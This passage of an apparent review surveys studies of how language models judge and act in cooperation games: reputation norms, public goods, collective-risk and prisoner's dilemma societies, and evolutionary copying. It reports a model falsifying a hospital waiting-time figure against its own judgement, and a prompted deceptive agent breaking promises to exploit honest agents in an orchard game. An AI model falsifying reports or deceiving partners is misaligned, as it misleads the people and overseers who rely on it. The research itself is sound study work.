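Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, put these situations to 21 LLMs. Each prompt tells the model what it previously thought of the recipient, describes the donor's decision to help or not, and asks for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". By combining five wordings, 16 names and a range of situations, the researchers produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four entries in a norm. The table shows how often some of the models judged the donor good:

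| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3% | 100% | 31% | Image scoring, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing, roughly |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
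| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Approves of nearly everyone |

Nineteen of the 21 models always approved of helping good recipients, and only Llama 2 7B approved of refusing them more than a quarter of the time. Fifteen also approved of helping bad recipients at least 95 percent of the time. Approval of refusing a bad recipient, which is Ana's case, ranged from 1 to 84 percent across the models.

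Pires and colleagues conclude that most model families are moving from image scoring towards simple standing as they get newer and larger. Part of this shift is greater leniency towards all refusals. GPT-4o approves of refusing a bad recipient 38 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also approves of refusing a good one 17 points more often. The gap between the two approval rates, which shows how much the recipient's reputation matters, grew from 28 to 49 points. So the GPT family did shift towards simple standing, but by less than the last column of answers suggests. The Llama and Gemma families don't follow the trend, and none of the models is more recent than early 2025.

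The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 need more caution, because both models often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues excluded unusable answers, so these models' approval rates for donors who refused cover only the stories they judged.

### What each norm does to a population

Pires and colleagues then asked how much people would cooperate if everyone adopted an LLM's verdicts. Their simulated population has 100 players who always help, never help or help only recipients they consider good. The model works as follows:

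1. Players meet in donation games with b = 5c, and everyone else judges the donor by the LLM's norm. One percent of intended donations fail, and observers misremember one percent of the reputations they assign.
2. Once reputations have settled, each strategy has an average payoff.
3. Players compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better. If the other player earns d more, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random.

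The *cooperation index* is the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps. When everyone knows the same reputations, the index is about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning.

Ana's payoffs help explain the order. Under stern judging, someone who helps everyone loses 6 points each time they help a bad recipient instead of refusing. Under simple standing they lose only 1, so indiscriminate helpers can become common, and defectors do well among them. Glynatsi and colleagues show that the two norms become unstable at the same ratio of benefit to cost, but that players lose more by departing from stern judging. Shunning does worst because donors lose their good reputation merely by meeting a bad recipient.

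Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the top score. GPT-4o does worse than its resemblance to simple standing would suggest, because it sometimes approves of donors who refuse good recipients. Llama 2 7B approves of nearly everyone, so defectors keep their good reputations and cooperation never develops.

The simulation uses a model's approval rate as the probability of approval in each encounter. But Pires and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a rate of 50 percent mostly means the model approved in some stories and not others. A community that kept facing one kind of story might follow a much more consistent norm than the average and reach a different level of cooperation.

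### When observers disagree

The ranking changes when each person keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Suppose two observers watch the same donor, and one thinks the recipient is good while the other thinks the recipient is bad. Their verdicts on the donor are then:

| Norm | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both say good | Both say bad |
| Simple standing | Both say good | They disagree |
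| Stern judging | They disagree | They disagree |
| Shunning | They disagree | Both say bad |

Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about one person will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses to help that person. Uchida and Sasaki prove that, with any private information or errors of judgement, each person ends up considering any other good with probability 1/2. Helping then does nothing for a person's reputation. In Pires and colleagues' simulations, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm accordingly falls from the highest level among the norms they highlight to almost none. Under the norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, cooperation stays moderate either way.

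Consulting the same LLM wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because each user would describe the recipient from their own point of view. Talking to one another would reduce them. In Pires and colleagues' model, people can adopt someone else's opinion, and disagreement falls to about 37 percent of its original level after as many of these exchanges as there are people.

Pires and colleagues find that only norms close to image scoring sustain cooperation when reputations are private, but this probably doesn't hold in general. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, prove that cooperation can also be stable under simple standing when reputations are private, though never under stern judging. They test whether a cooperative population can resist newcomers with other strategies, while Pires and colleagues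 measure average cooperation in a population whose strategies keep changing. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* suggests that more detailed reputation scores could also help sustain cooperation.

A judge like Llama 3.3 70B could therefore work for a marketplace with one public rating for each seller, but it would be a poor choice for agents that each keep their own notes.

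### Names, stories and instructions

Changing only the names in Pires and colleagues' stories shifted average approval by up to almost 10 percent. Models were more forgiving when a woman refused to help a man than the other way round, and their approval also varied with the region a name suggested. The situation had a larger effect than the names. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was nearly 40 percent lower in stories with a concrete need and explicit costs and benefits than in vague ones. Unlike the effect of names, this difference may be reasonable, since refusing money to someone who can't afford food is worse than declining an unspecified favour.

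The researchers also tried to steer four of the models by adding a sentence to the prompt. The results were:

- **Maximize cooperation.** All four models moved towards image scoring, although Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing a bad recipient fell from 70 to 44 percent.
- **Reward cooperation and discourage defection.** Approval of refusing a bad recipient fell in all four, most of all in Gemini, to 30 percent.
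- **Imagine being the donor.** Phi-4 became more forgiving of such refusals (from 53 to 84 percent), while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher on donors who helped.
- **Imagine everyone judging this way.** Llama 3.1 8B condemned almost everybody. Its approval of helping a good recipient dropped from 85 to 2 percent.

Instructing the models to maximize cooperation may well backfire. They apparently take the instruction to mean approving of cooperative acts, rather than working out which verdicts would make people cooperate. In the simulation with public reputations, image scoring supports much less cooperation than stern judging or simple standing, so the instruction probably makes Gemini's verdicts less effective at supporting cooperation. It could help Llama 3.1 8B, which starts out closer to shunning, and it makes more sense where reputations are private.

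### One bad member in a group

In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at the same time. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the theory to a three-player public goods game. They checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a rule for acting, and found 128 that keep cooperation high even when contributions grow very little in the pot. All 128 follow a principle they call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should contribute when both partners are good, and a good player should hold back when exactly one partner is bad.

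A new kind of defector starts out rare. If 2 percent of players are bad, a player has exactly one bad partner in about 3.9 percent of games and two in 0.04 percent. The defector's success therefore depends on how good players respond to a single bad partner. Suppose each of three players can put 1 point into a pot that is doubled and split equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1 point. A defector gains 4/3 if the other two contribute, so defection spreads, but it gains nothing if they hold back. How a norm judges groups with two bad partners hardly matters, and the 128 norms differ freely on this.

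Wei and colleagues go too far in calling the rule both necessary and sufficient. With a pot that doubles, they count 656 stable cooperative combinations, and only 128 follow the rule. The others support less cooperation and disappear when the pot grows by just 10 percent instead of doubling. The rule also doesn't guarantee recovery from a bad start. In 12 of the 128 combinations, once too few players have good reputations, the others can't regain theirs and cooperation stays low.

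The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a player's action was acceptable, 50 times for each combination of action and reputations. They used three prompts. The first gave only the rules of the game and the reputations, the second added the common features of the leading eight, and the third explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and that holding back could sometimes be justified.

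With the basic prompt, both models judged others in a way close to image scoring. With either of the other prompts, they became less willing to approve of contributing alongside two bad partners and more willing to approve of holding back. These were the largest changes, although these verdicts matter least for stability. The most important verdict for stability is to accept a good player's refusal to contribute when exactly one partner is bad, and the models did this only occasionally.

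This result is less damning than it seems, because holding back also hurts the good partner and a judge could object to it as unfair. Neither of the longer prompts gives a reason why one bad partner should be enough to justify it. The wording also favours contributors, and repeating each question 50 times can't correct for that. Wei and colleagues label the actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but describe X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden".

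The newer models in this study look less sophisticated than the ones Pires and colleagues tested, many of which were moving away from image scoring, but the prompts could explain the difference. Wei and colleagues always state the cost of contributing, and the models in the other study were much less likely to approve of refusing bad recipients when the prompt spelled out costs and benefits. Wei and colleagues also use an abstract game with a mixed group, while Pires and colleagues use everyday stories with a single recipient. In both studies, LLMs readily approve of helping but are much less consistent about justified refusals. Both studies also push the models towards a yes-or-no verdict on these refusals, where people tend to withhold judgement.

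### Do models act as they judge?

Agents give up some of their own payoff when they help others but not when they judge them, so *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats acting and judging as two separate policies. An LLM's two policies could work badly together. CoopEval's models usually defected on partners who had just defected, but in Pires and colleagues' study, 11 of the 21 models approved of refusing to help a bad recipient less than half the time. A population that acted like CoopEval's models and judged like these 11 would punish defectors and then punish the agents who had punished them. The two studies mostly used different models, so their results suggest this risk but don't establish that it occurs.

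A model's judgments of others may be a poor guide to how it plays. Llama 3.3 70B approved of every donor who helped a good recipient, but in the 25-model study described earlier, it rarely cooperated even after its opponent had cooperated. These results may not be contradictory, because the games in that study involved direct reciprocity and the model's own points were at stake.

Few tests measure both how a model judges others and how it acts itself. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip study judge donors and also act as donors, but the main results report the tone of their messages and their rate of giving separately. The closest comparison of judging and acting comes from outside reputation games. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, wrote 248 short scenarios with the help of two LLMs and gave each to a model twice, first asking what a character should do and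 then putting the model in the character's place. In one scenario, a hospital employee reports the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus and save three jobs if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the employee should report the true figure, but in the employee's place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo acted against its own judgement about one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Tulu 3 had no detectable gap. Tulu 3 has the same base model as Llama and differs only in its later training. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the models could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. OLMo and Llama acted more in line with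 their judgements when they reasoned about the stakes first.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models' own decisions follow what they consider right rather than what they expect people to do. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between models' judgments and their actions widens sharply once they act as autonomous agents. Whether a model acts on its judgments therefore has to be measured for that model, in the setting where it will be used.

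A researcher could easily test whether a model follows the reputation rules it applies to others. They could have the model judge donors who help or refuse recipients with good or bad reputations, then make it the donor, with the same recipients, and have it lose points each time it gives. Repeating the donor task with public and with anonymous choices would show whether a model that refuses bad recipients does so on principle or only when it expects observers to approve.

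## Whether cooperation survives in groups

Cooperation in a group is resilient if it continues when some members defect or the end of the game is near. Either can start a decline, because agents that meet a defector may become wary of everyone, and a known last round gives each player a reason to start defecting just before the others do.

Embrey and colleagues found that people who play many short games learn to defect earlier. But Mao, Dworkin and colleagues found that some people keep cooperating even when partners defect on them, and that these "resilient cooperators" can sustain cooperation in the wider population (*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, 2017).

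A short calculation shows how a minority can do this. Take a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A share *r* of the players are resilient cooperators, who play tit-for-tat to the very end. The others cooperate through round 7 and defect from round 8 on. A selfish player could do what the others do, start defecting a round earlier, or hold out until round 10. Compared with doing what the others do, the two alternatives change the player's total as follows:

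| Plan | Against one of the others | Against a resilient cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Start defecting in round 7 | +2 | −2 |
| Hold out until round 10 | −1 | +4 |

If *r* is the share of players who are resilient, defecting earlier gains 2 − 4*r* points on average and holding out gains 5*r* − 1. Holding out gains more once *r* exceeds 1/3, so players should then stop defecting earlier and earlier. If at least half the players are resilient, defecting earlier gains nothing.

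### SODE's society of five

The third part of SODE tests whether resilient cooperators have this effect on LLMs. Jung and colleagues put five copies of one model into a small society. In each episode, each of the ten possible pairs plays one ten-round match of known length. An agent sees the moves of the current match and an anonymous record of earlier episodes. It can therefore learn how cooperative the society is, but it can't recognise a partner. (The paper describes this record as totals of cooperative and defecting moves, while its appendix shows complete lists of moves, which contain much more information.)

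Depending on the condition, none, two or all five of the agents are resilient cooperators. An extra prompt tells these agents to cooperate by default, treat occasional defections as mistakes, punish only briefly and not defect at the end merely because the game is finite. The others receive only the standard prompt.

The next table shows how the uninstructed agents changed when two members of the society, rather than none, were resilient cooperators. τ is the round in which an agent first defects on a given partner, or 11 if it never does. The last column compares the resilient cooperators in this mixed society with those in a society made up only of them.

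| Model | Uninstructed agents: cooperation rate | Uninstructed agents: τ | Resilient cooperators: cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.142 | +1.34 | −0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | +0.118 | +0.46 | −0.190 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.009 | +0.03 | −0.121 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | −0.089 | −2.86 | −0.235 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.115 | 0.00 | −0.057 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators help only the reasoning models, the first three in the table. The reasoning models' results do differ from the other models', but Olmo's change is close to zero, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from Qwen and DeepSeek.

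The last column shows that the instructed agents of every model cooperated less when some of their partners lacked the instruction, so the prompt doesn't make them cooperate unconditionally. Gemma's cooperation rate fell by almost 25 percentage points. The prompt allows brief punishment, which explains some of the drop.

### Spillover or ordinary reciprocity?

Jung and colleagues call the change among uninstructed agents a "spillover", but the comparison doesn't establish that cooperation spreads through the society. An uninstructed agent in the mixed society has four partners, two of them resilient cooperators. If Qwen cooperated 28 percentage points more often with those two and exactly as before with the other two, its average would rise by the observed 14 points. That would be direct reciprocity, which SODE's partner test already measures.

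The partner test results support this simpler explanation. Qwen and DeepSeek responded most to generous partners in that test, and they also gain the most here. Llama cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and here it cooperates less when its partners become more cooperative. The two tests rank the five models in the same order, except that Olmo and Gemma swap places.

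Jung and colleagues could settle the question without running new games by comparing only the matches between two uninstructed agents. Each episode contains three such matches in the mixed society and ten in the society without resilient cooperators. If cooperation rises in those matches too, agents must be responding to their experience with other partners or to the record of earlier episodes.

The mixed society is also an easy test of resilience. When half of its partners are resilient cooperators, a selfish agent gains nothing by defecting before the last round, at least if those cooperators behave like tit-for-tat. A partner that punishes for one round and then cooperates again, like the Forgiver strategy described earlier, is easier to exploit.

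### Why the first defection says little about LLMs

τ is a convenient measure for people because they often cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. If τ falls from one match to the next, cooperation is unravelling. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that τ is harder to interpret for LLMs, which often defect once and return to cooperation, or switch back and forth.

For example, in a ten-round game, an agent with a 10 percent chance of defecting in each round has an expected τ of 6.9 and cooperates 90 percent of the time on average. An agent that cooperates for six rounds and then defects for the remaining four has almost the same τ, 7, but cooperates only 60 percent of the time.

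In both instruction-tuned models, τ didn't track how much the agents cooperated. Llama's uninstructed agents cooperated 11.5 points less in the mixed society, but their τ didn't change. Gemma's made only about 0.9 fewer cooperative moves per ten-round match, but their first defection came almost three rounds earlier. They may have defected once, early on, in matches where they previously hadn't defected at all. A more informative measure would also count how often an agent returns to cooperation after its first defection.

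Jung and colleagues also tested the mixed society with the reminder to think about the whole game. Qwen cooperated more and defected later, while the effect on Llama was weak and inconsistent. The partner test showed the same pattern, and both tests used one model of each type.

Their analysis of the agents' written reasons is less convincing. They report that without resilient cooperators, reasoning models use more defection-related words, but they count 0.54 such words per hundred for the reasoning models and 0.55 for the instruction-tuned models. For cooperation-related words, the rates are 0.70 for the reasoning models and 1.63 for the instruction-tuned models, but the latter is the average of 3.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for Llama.

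### Five defectors among 104 agents

SODE adds committed cooperators to a society but never committed defectors. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) added committed defectors. They connected 104 agents in a network, with an average of six neighbours each, and had neighbours play a five-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They prompted five randomly placed agents to defect in every round and, for comparison, ran the same population without these defectors.

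When every agent ran on GPT-5.5, the defectors reduced the cooperation rate from 95.4 to 83.0 percent. With GLM-4.7, the rate fell from 77.9 to 65.4 percent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30 percent to 1.54 points per move, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The cooperation rates count all 104 agents, so part of each drop comes from the defectors' own moves. If the five defectors never cooperated and had an average number of neighbours, the other 99 GPT-5.5 agents must have cooperated about 87 percent of the time, a drop of about 8 points rather than 12.

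Only about 5 percent of an ordinary agent's matches are with a defector. Even if ordinary agents never cooperated in those matches, their overall cooperation rate would fall by less than 5 points. At least 3 points of the GPT-5.5 decline, and at least about 5 points of the GLM-4.7 decline, must therefore come from matches between two ordinary agents. This is some evidence that defectors also reduce cooperation between ordinary agents, though it rests on averages of three runs without error margins.

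The agents' notes, which they carry from round to round as a short memory, suggest how it could happen. One agent that had met a defector resolved to defect against that defector in particular, but two others wrote that "Cooperation feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation". A general note like this may also make an agent more cautious with its other neighbours. Chen and colleagues selected these notes as illustrations, so the notes don't show how often agents generalise in this way.

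The same paper reports that a few extremists shift opinions in simulated elections, financial crises and epidemics, but this evidence is weaker. In the financial crisis, one extremist moved opinion as much as ten did, and the researchers compared the final opinions with a survey taken before any interaction. The crisis described in the prompt could therefore have caused most of the shift by itself. The prisoner's dilemma experiment avoids this problem because its comparison group also played all five rounds.

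### A shared target

In both societies, agents play in pairs, so they can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. They can't do this when the whole group shares a common pot. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied five models in a *collective-risk dilemma*, an existing game designed to represent efforts to prevent dangerous climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they choose privately and simultaneously whether to put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. Contributions are never refunded.

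If every player contributes the fair share of 20 units, or 2 per round, each is certain to keep 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does best by reaching the target exactly if *p* is above 1/2, and by giving nothing if *p* is below 1/2.

A selfish player faces the same comparison when the other five each give 20. Their 100 units fall short of the target, so the sixth player decides whether the group succeeds. Above *p* = 1/2, that player does better by giving the fair share, unlike in an ordinary public goods game. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute at any risk level below certainty, because one player's maximum of 40 units can't reach the target alone.

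Giving always lowers a player's own payoff and helps nobody when *p* is zero, or when the result can no longer change because the pool has already reached 120 or can't get there in the remaining rounds. If a model understands the situation and still contributes, it can't be doing so out of caution or concern for the group.

The five models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might use to run many agents. The Qwen and Grok versions don't reason before answering. They ran 3,950 games in total. In 550 of these, six copies of one model played together across eleven risk levels, and another 900 repeated this setup with other prompts or settings. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted players, and the remaining 1,500 mixed two models.

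### Giving when there is nothing to prevent

The next table shows the average contribution per player when all six players were copies of one model. The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels, and the payoffs are averaged over the lottery's possible outcomes.

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 25.5 |
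| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as they did when there was a risk. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk but gave the fair share at every positive risk level, whether 10 or 90 percent. Human groups in the original experiment with these rules reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

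Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's kept 5, so the success rate alone would be misleading. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target around round 7, and its players then put in another 13 units each.

Risk aversion could explain why the models pay at low risk, since a very risk-averse player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 percent chance of 40, but it can't explain why they pay at zero risk. The prompt's wording is a better explanation, because the standard version states that the group "must" reach the target but doesn't specify what the player should aim for.

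Huynh and colleagues tested this in two steps. Neutral wording changed little, and four models still gave about 18 units or more at zero risk. When the researchers added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Claude's contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.1 to 4.8, while Grok's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7. Much of the pointless giving apparently came from models treating reaching the target as their task.

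Even with a clear goal, most models didn't adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still gave their full share at 10 percent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly gave more when the risk was higher, as the payoffs justify, contributing 7.7 units at 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent.

### Right answers, unchanged play

The models might have contributed too much because they couldn't do the arithmetic. To check, Huynh and colleagues asked one player in 150 games which of two plans has the higher average payoff: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls, so the answers never became part of the game.

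Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. In the first half of the games at 10 percent risk, 97 percent of these three models' answers were that contributing nothing earns more. Yet the same players contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10 percent risk and 20.3 at 90 percent.

Qwen's answers were less accurate but matched its play just as poorly. It always answered that contributing nothing gives a higher payoff, even at 90 percent risk, and still contributed 18 units. The models also answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly.

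This shows that good answers about a game are not enough to predict good play. Claude would have had a perfect score on a benchmark that contained only questions about payoffs. The result doesn't prove that the models knew the best move and ignored it, because the question spells out a comparison that a player would otherwise have to think of, and the standard prompt doesn't tell players to maximize their payoff.

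### Scripted partners

Researchers can't tell whether a model responds to others from a group of identical players, so Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players. These always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or roughly copied the group's average from the previous round. The researchers could then calculate exactly the highest total the model could get.

With partners who always give 0 or always give 4, the best total for the model to give is zero, since it can't change the result. The models gave something in all 500 of these games. With the other two kinds of partner, the best total is zero below 50 percent risk and 20 above it. The models gave the best total in 186 of all 1,000 games, and in every one of these it was 20, which is also the fair share.

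The models didn't know that their partners followed scripts, so giving a little at first to see what happens could be sensible. Giving after the result can no longer change isn't. The table separates the two, in units per game:

| Model | Before the result is settled, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After the result is settled, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
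| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always stopped contributing once giving more was pointless. The prompt doesn't show the running total, so they must have inferred this from the list of past contributions. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. Bad arithmetic may explain some of this, but Qwen gave an average of 12 units to groups that could no longer succeed.

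The title "Cooperation without adaptation" is therefore a little too strong. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions across games with the three fixed-amount partners. The models adapted to what others gave but hardly at all to the risk, which explained at most 5 percent of the variation, even including its interaction with the type of partner. Grok's total depended mostly on its first move, which it tended to repeat. It opened with 4 in about half of its games.

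### One missing payment

Qwen's groups nearly always failed in the last round. Its players gave 2 units in 99 percent of their decisions in rounds 1 to 9, which typically brought the pool to 108. In round 10, 95 percent of the players gave nothing, and only 2 of 110 games reached the target. If every player had repeated its round 9 move, all 110 would have succeeded.

Skipping the last payment isn't selfishly rational here, unlike the end-of-game defection it resembles in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other five make their last payment, a player who skips saves 2 units but makes the whole group miss the target. At 90 percent risk, that player's expected payoff drops from 20 units to 2.2. Qwen also skipped about as often when its payment was needed as when it wasn't, so it seems to have reacted to the round number rather than to the amount in the pool.

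A single such player can ruin a group of otherwise reliable ones. The table shows how often groups reached the target at 10, 50 and 90 percent risk when Qwen took one of the six seats:

| Other model | Six players of this model | Five players and one Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
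| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Five Gemini players contribute 100 units and Qwen typically adds 18, so the group ends 2 units short of its target. Claude gives slightly more than its share, which is enough to cover the shortfall. Gemini's exact split earns the most when everyone is reliable, but the group misses its target if one player gives too little. This weakness doesn't show up in self-play, where Gemini never failed.

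Grok provides a much larger margin but keeps less for itself. With five Grok players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Whoever gives less in a group ends up with more on average, except when a catastrophe is certain. This matters once people start copying the agents that earn the most.

Qwen's last-round lapse also depends on the prompt. Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, including the reminder that the target amounts to "an average of 2 per player per round". Qwen's groups then reached the target in every game instead of none. But its players gave 34.8 units on average instead of 18.4, and their expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2. Counting only successful groups would miss this loss.

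### Shared resources and false promises

Groups can also fail by taking too much from a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents repeatedly decide how much to take and can discuss it between decisions. Most models of the time overused the resource until it collapsed, and only the strongest sometimes preserved it. A 2025 reproducibility study by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues confirmed the gap between large and small models and found that stronger models in mixed groups could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so GovSim's scores are mainly of historical interest.

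GovSim's agents could talk, which seems likely to help a group cooperate. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* that talking can also help an agent that exploits the group. In their game, four agents share an orchard for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent either harvests, which earns it a share of the apples, or cleans, which earns it nothing. The harvest begins to shrink once there are more than 15 units of waste. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so an average of two agents must clean each round to keep waste from growing.

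All the agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B, one of the models in SODE, with different private instructions. A benevolent agent doesn't deceive or take advantage of others, a deceptive one misleads them for its own benefit, and a neutral one simply maximizes its payoff. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three of another kind:

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each other agent | Group total |
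|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

Messages increased the group's total, but the deceptive agent took more than the whole increase, leaving the other three worse off. It had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The other three cleaned in 71 to 78 percent of rounds, up from about 62 percent. The orchard needs two cleaners, and these three agents supplied just under two on average at the old rate and slightly more than two at the new one. Their cooperation rate would therefore have risen as the exploitation got worse.

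Without a deceptive agent, messages could reduce the total. In a group of three neutral agents and one benevolent one, the total fell from 9.38 without messages to 8.38 with them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the drop to too much cleaning, which left apples unharvested.

The same deception worked badly in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the deceptive agent broke 84 percent of its promises to cooperate and its partners responded by defecting. But messages helped honest players. The game randomly flipped one move in ten, so partners couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal. When neutral agents could explain what had happened, they returned to cooperation after 22 percent of mutual defections, compared with 9 percent without messages.

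Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain the contrast by the options agents have in each game. An agent in the two-player game can withhold cooperation from the liar alone, but nobody in the orchard can exclude the liar from the harvest. The honest agents could stop cleaning, although the researchers say they can't, but this would also destroy their own harvest within about a dozen rounds. Agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game had a more precise remedy, because they could fine a free-rider directly. Nobody has tested whether fines would protect the orchard's honest agents.

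This experiment shows how much one lying agent can gain from three trusting copies of a fairly small model. A more capable model might detect sooner that the promised cleaning never happens. The deceptive agents were prompted to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that models deceive groups unprompted.

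## What spreads when successful agents are copied

In the orchard game, the deceptive agent earned at least five times as much as each honest one. Owners who compared results might well switch to deceptive agents, but in an orchard with four of them, none would have anyone to exploit. An agent's current score therefore isn't enough to predict which agents people will use once they have had time to copy whatever worked. Evolutionary game theory has standard ways to calculate this, and several research groups have applied them to LLMs.

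### Two models of copying

*Replicator dynamics* describe a very large population in which strategies that earn more gain share at the expense of the others. Suppose a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and everyone plays ten-round matches against random partners. The average totals are

tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

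Tit-for-tat earns more when 17x > 1, that is, when its share x is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. It grows until it takes over if it starts above that share, and dies out if it starts below it.

Tewolde and colleagues use a version of the replicator rule that multiplies each strategy's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If tit-for-tat starts at 20 percent, it earns 1.32 points a round and constant defection 1.08. One step gives

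new share = 0.2 × e^0.132 / (0.2 × e^0.132 + 0.8 × e^0.108) = 0.204

The change from 20 to 20.4 percent is small, but tit-for-tat's lead grows as its share does, and after about 70 steps it makes up 99 percent of the population.

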